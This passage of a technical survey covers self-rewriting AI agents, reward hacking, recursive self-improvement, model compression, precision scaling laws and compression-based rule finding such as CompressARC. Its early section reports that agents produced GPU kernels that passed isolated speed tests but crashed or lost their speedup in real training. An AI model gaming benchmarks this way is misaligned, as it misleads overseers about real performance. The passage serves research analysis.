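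Agent 85 also did better than the starting agent on FML-Bench, which limits the number of steps instead of the cost. Shorter prompts allowed no extra attempts there, so agent 85 gained from more than cheaper prompts. Part of the gap on FML-Bench arose because five of the starting agent's 54 runs ended early, when their prompts exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once).

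Agent 47 did about as well as agent 85 on three of the benchmarks. The last two accepted rewrites raised the grade but clearly improved results only on ALE-Bench.

### Less reward hacking

The researchers measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the selection tasks. Each agent tried to make kernels faster in an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train small neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it beat the original by more than 2% in the isolated test but crashed during training or lost more than half its speedup.

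They checked 38 combinations of kernel and training program. The rate was 55% (about 21 combinations) for the starting agent, 39% (about 15) for agent 47 and 32% (about 12) for agent 85. The human-built agent's rate was also 39%, so agent 85 improved on it by only about three combinations.

AIDE² did not try to reduce reward hacking directly, but its hidden scores favoured programs that also worked on new data. One accepted change reminded the model, in every request for code, that hidden data would decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. This reminder could account for much of the fall in reward hacking, but the researchers did not establish which rewrites were responsible. If the reminder was the main cause, a person could quickly add it to any agent.

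### Is it recursive?

In the eight-day run, the human-built agent proposed every change. It edited the agents that AIDE² discovered, and none of them took over the editing. Li and colleagues call a process recursive if it keeps improved versions that later rounds can start from, and AIDE² meets that condition. The stricter definition also requires the improved agent to be better at producing the next improvement.

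Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They had agent 47 improve its own code, gave the human-built agent the same job, and ran each three times for 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for agent 47 and 0.782 for the human-built agent. Agent 47 approached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion. With three runs per agent, the test could have detected only a large difference.

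The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents offer better evidence of recursion, since both did better when improved agents made the changes. Their original agents had only a couple of basic tools, so the way they edited code had plenty of room to improve. In AIDE², the discovered agent had to beat an improver that was already the product of two years of engineering. The results so far suggest that these systems can turn a crude improver into a competent one, but they haven't shown that a competent improver can make itself much better.

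### The harness and the model

None of these systems changed the parameters of their language models. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement.

A better harness can matter as much as a better model. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with agent 85's harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting agent's. In this experiment, 48 of the starting agent's 300 runs ended early because their prompts outgrew the context window, which may have widened the gap. The best harness from the Darwin Gödel Machine also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. That model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original harness and 59.5% with the improved one.

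A harness helps less when the model already does well without it. On MLE-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored about the same with agent 85's harness as with the starting one. SICA made little progress on difficult mathematics and science questions, where its main agent often just passed the question to a reasoning model. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added steps interrupted that model's own reasoning and made the results worse.

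Switching to a newer model can also provide much of the improvement that comes from a better harness. The Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent solved 20% of its SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Wang and colleagues ran essentially the same agent with GPT-5 mini, it solved 40% of a similar set before any rewriting. That 20-point difference is two-thirds of what the Darwin Gödel Machine gained in 80 rounds of rewriting.

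Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future agent could rewrite the script that trains its own model, but they left this out because it takes too much computation. The agents in AI4AI-Bench did rewrite training code, but for other, smaller models. Computation is a large part of the reason that self-rewriting agents change their harness and not their model. AIDE² tested a proposal about every two hours, and a system that had to train a new large model for each test could try very few ideas.

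## Making trained models smaller

Model compression changes the language model itself, whereas agents that rewrite their own harness leave it unchanged. Of the main compression methods, quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, pruning deletes parameters, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Developers often combine all three.

### Quantisation

A parameter usually takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, or 35 GB at 4 bits each. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so quantisation has to round every parameter.

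The simplest rule spaces these values evenly. If the largest weight in a group has size *m*, a version with *b* bits uses the step

Δ = *m* / (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

and replaces each weight *w* with

*ŵ* = Δ × round(*w*/Δ).

Rounding a weight to the nearest point on a grid with step Δ produces an error of at most Δ/2. If the errors are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their average square is Δ²/12. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, which roughly quadruples the average squared error.

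Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7. With 4 bits the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.2315. A single large weight can make the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the largest were 7, the 4-bit step would be 1, and every weight between -0.5 and 0.5 would become zero.

Most formats therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scale. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a format with an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights. The scales raise the storage needed to 4.5 bits per weight, or about 39 GB for the 70-billion-parameter model. The format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times the scale, with either sign, so its values are closest together near zero.

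In practice, memory use falls by less than the bit count suggests, because a running model also needs working memory and developers often keep some parts at higher precision. *FAIR-Calib* (2026) measured a 3.1- to 3.2-fold reduction at 4 bits, rather than the ideal fourfold. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B needed 148.2 GB at 16 bits and 53.6 GB at 4 bits, and its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.1%. The 8-bit version scored only 65.1%, so the rounding method can matter more than the number of bits.

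### Pruning

A weight's effect on a network's output depends on both its size and the value it multiplies, so the obvious way to prune a network, deleting the smallest weights, is crude. Suppose a network computes 0.1*x* + 2*y*, where *x* is usually about 100 and *y* about 0.5. Deleting the 0.1 changes the result by about 10, while deleting the 2 changes it by about 1.

In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed estimating the damage directly, in a method they called Optimal Brain Damage. If a weight changes by *d*, the loss changes by approximately

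*gd* + ½*hd*²,

where *g* is the gradient and *h* is the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. Training has already brought the gradient close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. Deleting a weight *w* means changing it by −*w*, so the damage is about ½*hw*². If the loss in the example is half the squared error, the curvatures are *x*² and *y*², or 10,000 and 0.25. The estimated damage is 50 for the small weight and 0.5 for the large one.

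This estimate treats each weight separately. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Babak Hassibi and David Stork published a few years later, also lets the remaining weights adjust. It uses the Hessian *H*, a table of curvatures for every pair of weights, and estimates the damage from deleting weight *q* as

*w*_*q*² / (2[*H*⁻¹]_*qq*),

where [*H*⁻¹]_*qq* is the entry for that weight in the inverse of the table. If a network computes 0.3*x* + 0.5*y* and the two inputs are always equal, it can delete the first weight and raise the second to 0.8 without any damage. The earlier method would miss this.

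For 70 billion weights, the full table would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. SparseGPT, a pruning method from 2023, avoids this by pruning one layer at a time to limit the change in that layer's output, which requires a much smaller table. GPTQ, a widely used quantisation method, applies the same idea to rounding. After it rounds some weights, it adjusts the others to offset the error.

Structured pruning deletes whole components instead of scattered weights. Bercovich, Abramovich and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B*, shrank the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model and sent each word through fewer of them. This cut the model from 120.7 billion to 75.3 billion parameters. Its average accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.7%, and a server could produce about twice as much text. Both models ran at 4 bits, so the speedup did not come from quantisation.

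### Distillation

Ordinary training shows a model only the word that actually came next. In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, supplies a probability for every possible next word, and the smaller student learns to match them. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

where *p* and *q* are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over every word *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

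For the text "the cat sat on the", suppose the teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, "sofa" 0.3 and "floor" 0.1, and the student gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is about 0.12. To reduce it, the student has to learn that "sofa" is a more likely ending than "floor", which it could not learn from a single sentence ending in "mat". Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who popularised the method in 2015, also divided the scores behind both sets of probabilities by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the unlikely words have more influence on the student.

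NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) gives the loss for a model with 30 billion parameters as

0.9 × KL + 0.1 × the ordinary next-word loss.

NVIDIA used only the teacher's 128 most likely words at each point and grouped the rest together, so the second term gives the student more practice with rare words. Distillation on this scale takes a lot of computation. Here the student processed a trillion tokens (words or word fragments).

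### Accuracy, memory and speed

NVIDIA used all three methods to fit a large model onto a laptop (*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, 2026). It pruned a model from 120 billion parameters to 74 billion while distilling from the original, then trained the result further. Finally, it stored most of the weights in about 2 bits each and distilled again to recover some of the lost accuracy.

| | Original | After pruning and retraining | At about 2 bits |
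|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the parameters | 240 GB | 148 GB | 22.1 GB |
| Average of 14 test scores | 56.7 | 53.2 | 51.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90.8% | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 61.9% | 53.9% | 51.0% |
| Recall of facts | 26.0% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

The final model is about 11 times smaller than the original, and its average score is about a tenth lower. It writes 84 tokens per second on the laptop, with help from a small extra model that drafts several tokens for the main model to check at once. In NVIDIA's tests, a large model at very low precision did better than a smaller one at higher precision when both had to fit in the same memory.

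Milder compression can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged. At 4 bits, Nemotron 3.5 Super kept 99.62% of its original score on the median of 36 benchmarks and produced text 2.43 times as fast.

A median can hide large losses on difficult tasks, though. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) reduced a small reasoning model to 4-bit precision, and its accuracy on AIME25, a mathematics competition, fell from 79.6% to 62.9%. Distillation raised it to only 68.5%. The 4-bit model did as well as the original on easy programming problems, but its score on hard ones fell from 33.9% to 24.4%. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, which gives small errors more chances to affect the answer.

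### Training at low precision

Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives this as the reason for letting its reasoning model adapt to rounding during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how such training works. The program keeps a precise copy of each weight but computes the loss with the rounded version. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The program therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient, and updates the precise copy.

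As a result, Kimi K2 Thinking generates text about twice as fast. Artificial Analysis (2025) puts its size at about 594 GB, compared with just over 1,000 GB for its 8-bit predecessor. It is larger than the 500 GB that a trillion parameters would take at 4 bits because Moonshot converted only part of the model. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's 4-bit model all use 4 bits mainly for the experts, which hold most of the parameters, and keep other parts at higher precision.

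This kind of training makes the finished model cheaper to run, but most of the training arithmetic still uses more than 4 bits. NVIDIA's method does most of the matrix multiplications in training at 4 bits and rounds gradients up or down at random. For example, 2.3 becomes 3 in 30% of cases and 2 in the rest, so the result is correct on average. Rounding to the nearest whole number would always give 2, repeating the same error at every step.

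NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this way. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for an 8-bit version. It did worse on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA then used the same method to train Nemotron 3 Super, which has about 120 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits late in training reduced the loss but did not improve results on practical tasks.

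No large model has yet been trained successfully without some higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model with 4 bits in every layer broke down after about 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network at 16 bits, the model finished a trillion-token run with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit model.

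### Why a smaller file may not run faster

Shrinking a model's file makes it faster when the chip spends most of its time reading parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. NVIDIA's B200 reads about 8 trillion bytes per second, so it takes 17.5 milliseconds to read all the parameters, as it must for each token. This limits the model to 57 tokens per second for a single user. At 4 bits per parameter, the limit rises to 229.

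The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip then uses each parameter it reads in more calculations. *QTALE* (2026) points out that quantisation does not reduce the number of operations. If the chip has to convert 4-bit weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, the arithmetic takes as long as it would with 16-bit weights. Under the roofline model, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck on a B200 at about 70 users with 4-bit weights and about 281 with 16-bit ones. Above about 281 users, both versions run at the same speed, ignoring the memory each user's conversation needs.

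A chip that can multiply 4-bit numbers directly avoids this problem. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips can't do this, but its Blackwell chips can, and they multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single 4-bit model file that runs with 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell, while on Hopper only the weights are in 4 bits.

With suitable hardware, the speedup can exceed the reduction in size. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a 4-bit model on four GPUs produced 6.0 times as much text per GPU as the 16-bit version on eight when each user received 50 tokens per second, and 4.2 times as much when each user received 100. The smaller parameters also left about 40% more memory per GPU for users' conversations.

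New formats also need new kernels. One popular program for running language models had no efficient code for Bolt's 2-bit format on laptop chips. Its drafting method also ran 70% worse than in a rival program until NVIDIA wrote efficient code for it. A smaller number format can even be slower. Bercovich and colleagues kept part of their model's working memory in 32 bits on Hopper because the 16-bit version needed random rounding, which Hopper can only do in software.

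Pruning scattered weights may bring no speedup, since an ordinary kernel takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Some recent chips can skip zeros, but only in a fixed pattern, usually two zeros in every four weights. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) combines this pattern with 4-bit numbers on NVIDIA's newest chips. The pattern restricts which weights a method can remove, so the method may have to remove some that matter.

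### How much a parameter can hold

A file with 2 bits per parameter can't hold more than 2 bits of information per parameter, so compressing a model far enough must destroy something it has learned. Researchers have tried to measure how close trained models come to this limit.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on artificial facts and found that they could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with the parameters rounded to 8 bits. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) mentions an estimate that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters.

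Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can memorise by training them on random strings. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. They gave models of various sizes more and more data until the amount memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

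So most of the bits in a 16-bit parameter don't store knowledge, which helps to explain why 4-bit models work so well. A 70-billion-parameter model filled to capacity would hold about 17.5 GB of knowledge by the first estimate and 31.5 GB by the second, and its 4-bit file takes up 35 GB. The estimates come from small models and artificial data. A real model may not be full, and it also has to store skills, which are harder to count in bits than facts.

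Bolt's results fit this pattern. Its score for recalling facts fell by 35% overall, while its score on science questions fell by only 5%. Part of the fall may have occurred because the smaller model declined to answer more often.

### Scaling laws for precision

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits *P*. They trained 465 small models at different precisions and found that training at low precision has much the same effect as having fewer parameters:

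loss = *AN*_eff^(−α) + *BD*^(−β) + *E*, with *N*_eff = *N*(1 − *e*^(−*P*/γ))³.

The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The cube appears because training rounds three things: the weights, the intermediate values and the stored values that attention uses. If γ were 3, for example, a model with 10 billion parameters trained at 8 bits would behave like one with 8.1 billion. At 4 bits it would behave like one with 4.0 billion, and at 3 bits like one with 2.5 billion. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar law for models with very few bits per weight.

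Kumar and colleagues assumed that training compute is proportional to the number of bits, and calculated that 7 or 8 bits give the best model for a fixed amount of compute. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to make up for the lost precision. NVIDIA's use of 4 bits for Nemotron 3 Super suggests that the best choice also depends on the number format and the chip. On the newest Blackwell chips, 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, rather than twice as fast, as Kumar and colleagues assumed.

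A second law covers models that developers round after training. The extra loss is

δ = *C* × (*D*^*a* / *N*^*b*) × *e*^(−*P*/*c*),

where *C*, *a*, *b* and *c* are again fitted constants. It grows with the amount of training data, possibly because a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights. Eventually, further training harms the rounded model more than it helps. This would be a serious limit, since companies often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

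Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, attribute the increase in rounding error to the learning rate rather than to the amount of training data. They rounded the weights in hundreds of saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one model, the error from rounding stayed roughly constant for about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply when its developers began lowering the learning rate. In their own experiments, models trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens had similar errors once the learning rate had fallen. Earlier studies had often changed the learning-rate schedule along with the amount of data, which made the two effects hard to separate.

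The damage from rounding also depends on curvature, by the same formula as for pruning. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found signs that higher learning rates and averaging several versions of a model lead to flatter solutions. In their smallest model the error still grew somewhat with more data, so the amount of data may matter too. But developers can reduce the problem by choosing a different schedule, and heavily trained models don't necessarily compress badly.

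### The lottery-ticket hypothesis

If engineers can delete most of a network after training, they might have been able to train a smaller one from the start. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested this on small image classifiers. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to the values they had before training. They then trained this smaller network, and in some experiments repeated the process several times.

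Some of the resulting networks had 10% to 20% of the original weights, or fewer, and still matched the full network's accuracy. The same networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy when Frankle and Carbin gave them new random starting values. The researchers called the successful networks winning tickets because a large network contains so many smaller ones that at least one is likely to have a lucky combination of connections and starting values.

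The results suggest that these networks were much larger than they needed to be to represent a solution, though training may have needed the extra size to find one. The only known way to identify a winning ticket was to train the full network first, so the discovery saved no training time. In larger networks, the method worked only if researchers reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of from the start. Other researchers found that when they removed whole components instead of scattered weights, the smaller network often did just as well when trained from new random weights.

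Image classifiers with a few categories also need to store much less information than language models do. Deleting 70% of the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older language model, seriously damages it unless the remaining weights are then trained further. AI4AI-Bench uses OPT-6.7B to test how well AI agents can prune models.

### Automated searches and AI agents

Much of the automation in compression comes from older kinds of search. For Bolt, NVIDIA had to choose how many experts to keep in each of 40 layers and how large to make them. Even with only five options per layer for the number of experts and four for their size, there are about 10⁵² combinations. The search gave every option a weight and adjusted these weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for exceeding the memory limit. It chose a design within the first 8 billion tokens of a 120-billion-token training run.

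Bercovich and colleagues replaced one layer at a time with a smaller version, measured the effect, and used a standard optimisation method to choose the best combination. This assumes that the effects of separate changes add up, which is only roughly true. They therefore pruned in three rounds, with distillation and new measurements between them, which raised the average score by 0.57 points compared with a single round. For quantisation, they copied the main pattern from the layer precisions that an automatic tool had chosen for an earlier model, instead of running the tool on the new one. This gave similar accuracy with slightly more compression.

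These searches choose among options that people have defined, whereas agents in AI4AI-Bench can rewrite the whole method. In the pruning task, the agents must delete 70% of OPT-6.7B's weights and keep perplexity as low as possible. The existing method scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights and stops, which gives a perplexity of 53.4.

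Of the 29 configurations that Chi and colleagues tested, 27 beat the recipe, and the best reached a perplexity of 13.0. One agent that reached just over 13 used a different rule to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the remaining ones. It then distilled the original model into the pruned one, first layer by layer and then as a whole. Its first attempt had a perplexity of 572, which the agent traced to a bug that overwrote the first layer's input.

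In published tests, the full model has a perplexity of about 10.9 on this text. The best agents therefore undid nearly 90% of the damage, measured on the benchmark's logarithmic scale, far more than a reader would guess from their score of 0.42.

The comparison with the existing recipe is not quite fair, though, because the recipe prunes the model without retraining it, while the rules allowed agents to add as much training as they could fit into 12 hours. Retraining a pruned model is standard practice, and NVIDIA's engineers did the same for Bolt. The agents showed good judgement in combining known techniques, but the result is not evidence of a new pruning algorithm. The test also measures only perplexity, and the deleted weights can be scattered anywhere, so the pruned model might run no faster.

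### More experiments on the same hardware

A model that takes less compute to run helps researchers whose experiments consist largely of running models. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model must generate many attempts at each problem before it can learn from them, and DeepSeek uses 4-bit weights for this step. NVIDIA used a language model to translate English text into Indian languages as training data. With 8-bit weights, a faster attention kernel and a small drafting model, the same GPUs translated 2.49 times as much text.

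These are constant-factor gains, and quantisation soon reaches its limit. Halving 16 bits four times leaves a single bit, and accuracy suffers well before then. Compression also doesn't change how a model learns, whereas a better learning algorithm could help models at any precision.

More experiments help to find such an algorithm only if small runs predict the results of large ones. When Agrusa and colleagues compared ways of training at 4 bits, weaker methods often looked better at first, and the ranking did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. A laboratory that used its savings for many short tests could easily have chosen the wrong method.

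## Finding rules by compressing data

Pruning and quantisation change a network's answers slightly. Lossless compression, which programs such as gzip perform on files, must reproduce the data exactly, so it can shorten a file only by exploiting some regularity in it, such as a repeated word or the rule that produced the data. A system that looks for the shortest description of its data might therefore find that rule without being told what kind to look for.

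### Kolmogorov complexity

A string of a million alternating binary digits (0101…) takes up a million bits if stored directly. The Python program `print("01"*500000)` prints the same string and has only 18 characters, or 144 bits. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no such short program, and about the best anyone can do is write a program that contains the whole string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program in one language can run in another if it is bundled with an interpreter. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for a puzzle with three small examples it can exceed the length of the data, so the choice of language largely decides which description is shortest.

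Most strings have no short description. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but only 2^(*n*−9) − 1 descriptions of *n* − 10 bits or fewer. Each describes one string, so fewer than one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. This holds for every method of compression. Compressors are useful because the files people keep, such as text and pictures, are among the few strings with a lot of structure.

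No program can compute *K*(*x*) for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above a billion bits. The second program might be only a million bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. (If the program that computes *K* were itself longer than a billion bits, the programmer would choose a larger number.)

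Upper bounds are much easier to prove, since the length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) uses this as a benchmark, in which a language model receives a sequence and has to write a short program that outputs it. The evaluator counts the program's length and runs it to check that the output matches the sequence, so a wrong program can't pass. But a good score doesn't show that the model has found the shortest program.

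### Minimum description length

Real data usually contain noise as well as a rule. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, handles both by choosing the hypothesis *H* that minimises

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* given *H*).

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* defines *L*(*H*) as the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and *L*(*D* given *H*) as the number needed to describe the data using the hypothesis.

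Suppose 1,000 digits alternate between 0 and 1, except for ten wrong digits, and a program for the alternating pattern takes 150 bits. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten positions out of 1,000, so listing the exceptions takes about 78 bits, plus 10 bits to record how many there are.

| Hypothesis | *L*(*H*) | *L*(*D* given *H*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
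| Alternating digits with ten exceptions | 150 | 88 | 238 |
| This exact string | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The last hypothesis fits the data perfectly, but only by memorising them, so it cannot predict the next digit. MDL also limits how complicated a rule can become. An extra clause that explained three of the ten exceptions would save about 20 bits, so it would be worth adding only if it took fewer bits to write.

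When the hypothesis is a neural network, *L*(*H*) depends on how the researcher encodes the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that their shortest total length is within a constant of that of any other two-part code. As with programming languages, the constant can be large.

### Prediction and compression

The other term is easy to calculate for a model that predicts each symbol from the ones before it. If the model gives the next symbol a probability of *p*, storing that symbol takes about −log₂ *p* bits. A symbol with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits, one with 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits.

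A file can't contain a fraction of a bit, so arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, stores the whole message as a single number between 0 and 1. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the word AIXI. Its example model gives A a probability of 0.45, which narrows the interval from 0–1 to 0–0.45. The model then gives I a probability of 0.6, which narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36, a width of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. After the last letter, the encoder picks a binary fraction inside the remaining interval. Specifying an interval of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* bits. The receiver runs the same model and recovers each letter by checking which part of the interval contains the number.

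The total length is the sum of −log₂ *p* over all the symbols, which is also the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model. A model with a lower loss on a text can therefore compress it into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out. At Recursive's autoresearch score of 0.9109 bits per byte, for example, the test text would take up about 11.4% of its original size, not counting the model.

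A compressor can also make predictions. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed version *k* bits longer, the implied probability of that letter is 2^(−*k*). Delétang and colleagues used gzip this way to complete the missing halves of pictures. The results were incoherent and much noisier than those of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model.

### Counting the model

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

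| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2, used in 7zip | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

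Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, but it also beat the standard compressors on images and speech while seeing only about two kilobytes at a time. (The paper's abstract gives slightly better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) The small model had learned patterns specific to Wikipedia and more than doubled the size of the other files.

The last column changes the ranking because it counts the size of the model, which a receiver needs to decode the file. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, or 14,000% of the data. It would beat LZMA2 only on about 950 GB or more of similar text, and even at 4 bits per parameter it would need about 240 GB of text. By the MDL standard, the best hypothesis in the table about this gigabyte of Wikipedia is the model with 3.2 million parameters.

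Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first block of data with the untrained network, both train on that block, and the sender then encodes the next block with the improved network. By the end, the receiver has the data and can reproduce the trained network. The drawback is that both sides have to do all the training.

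*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this code to measure how complex a trained network is. The measure is the total number of bits used to encode the data during training, minus the number the finished network would need for the same data. A network that learns the rule from a few examples uses few extra bits on the early blocks, so the difference is small. In tests on two standard collections of small images, this measure had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the gap between a network's errors on its training data and on new data. Calculating it requires no held-out test set. The mathematical guarantee behind the measure covers networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Other researchers still dispute whether arguments from simplicity apply to very large networks.

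### CompressARC

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle collections that François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) present in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, starts with random weights and learns only from the puzzle it is solving, while nearly every other system learns from many puzzles or from internet data.

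Liao and Gu begin with an ideal they can't reach, the shortest program that prints all the puzzles and fills in the missing answers however it likes. A program that uses the hidden rule to print the known grids can print the missing one by the same rule at little extra cost, while an arbitrary answer would need extra instructions. Since nobody can search all programs, Liao and Gu restrict the search to one template:

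1. Generate a block of random numbers, *z*, from a stored seed.
2. Feed *z* to a small neural network that gives a probability for each colour in each cell.
3. Use another stored seed to pick colours so that every known grid comes out exactly right.

The length to minimise is then roughly

KL(distribution of *z*, pure noise) + Σ −log *p*(correct colour),

where the sum runs over the known cells. The KL term, the same measure that distillation uses, counts the information about the puzzle that *z* has to contain. The other term is the cost of correcting the network's predictions. The missing grid appears in neither, so the network fills it in freely. Finding the actual seeds would take time exponential in the KL term, so CompressARC only estimates their lengths and never produces the compressed file. Gradient descent adjusts the weights and the distribution of *z* for 2,000 steps. This takes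 about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report of a competition that gave the work third place among its papers.

In one puzzle, light-blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 steps, CompressARC's answer had the light-blue lines. After 200 it had blobs of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350 most boxes had the right colour. By the end, only four of the 18 parts of *z* still held information. They contained, among other things, the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. In some repeat runs, one of these four parts also lost all its information, and CompressARC then usually got the answer wrong.

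CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses at each. An ordinary image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from compression, because the two networks also had very different designs. Liao and Gu built CompressARC's network so that rotating a grid or swapping its colours changes the output in the same way, and added operations suited to the puzzles, such as shifting a grid by one cell. They used the training puzzles to guide this design. In MDL terms, they chose a language in which typical ARC rules are short.

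CompressARC's design also explains some of its failures. It can usually continue a pattern a short distance but not a long one, so on a puzzle that requires extending a pattern from the edge to the centre, it gets the outer part right and guesses the rest.

The formula counts bits less strictly than the theory suggests, because it leaves out the network's 76,000 weights, which add a constant if each has a fixed number of bits. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 152 kilobytes per puzzle, while the largest possible grid, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, needs less than 400 bytes. A complete program would be much longer than the puzzle it prints, so CompressARC actually minimises only the information that the network can't supply by itself.

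### CompressARC beside current systems

| System | What it learned from | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | The puzzle being solved | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% |
| Vakde's transformer | Training and evaluation puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2024) | Internet-scale data | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| Vakde's transformer | Training and evaluation puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 7% |
| AlexNot (2026) | No training; built-in concepts | ARC-AGI-2 | 13.33% |
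| Frieder's coding agents (2026) | A pretrained language model | ARC-AGI-2 | 87.22% |

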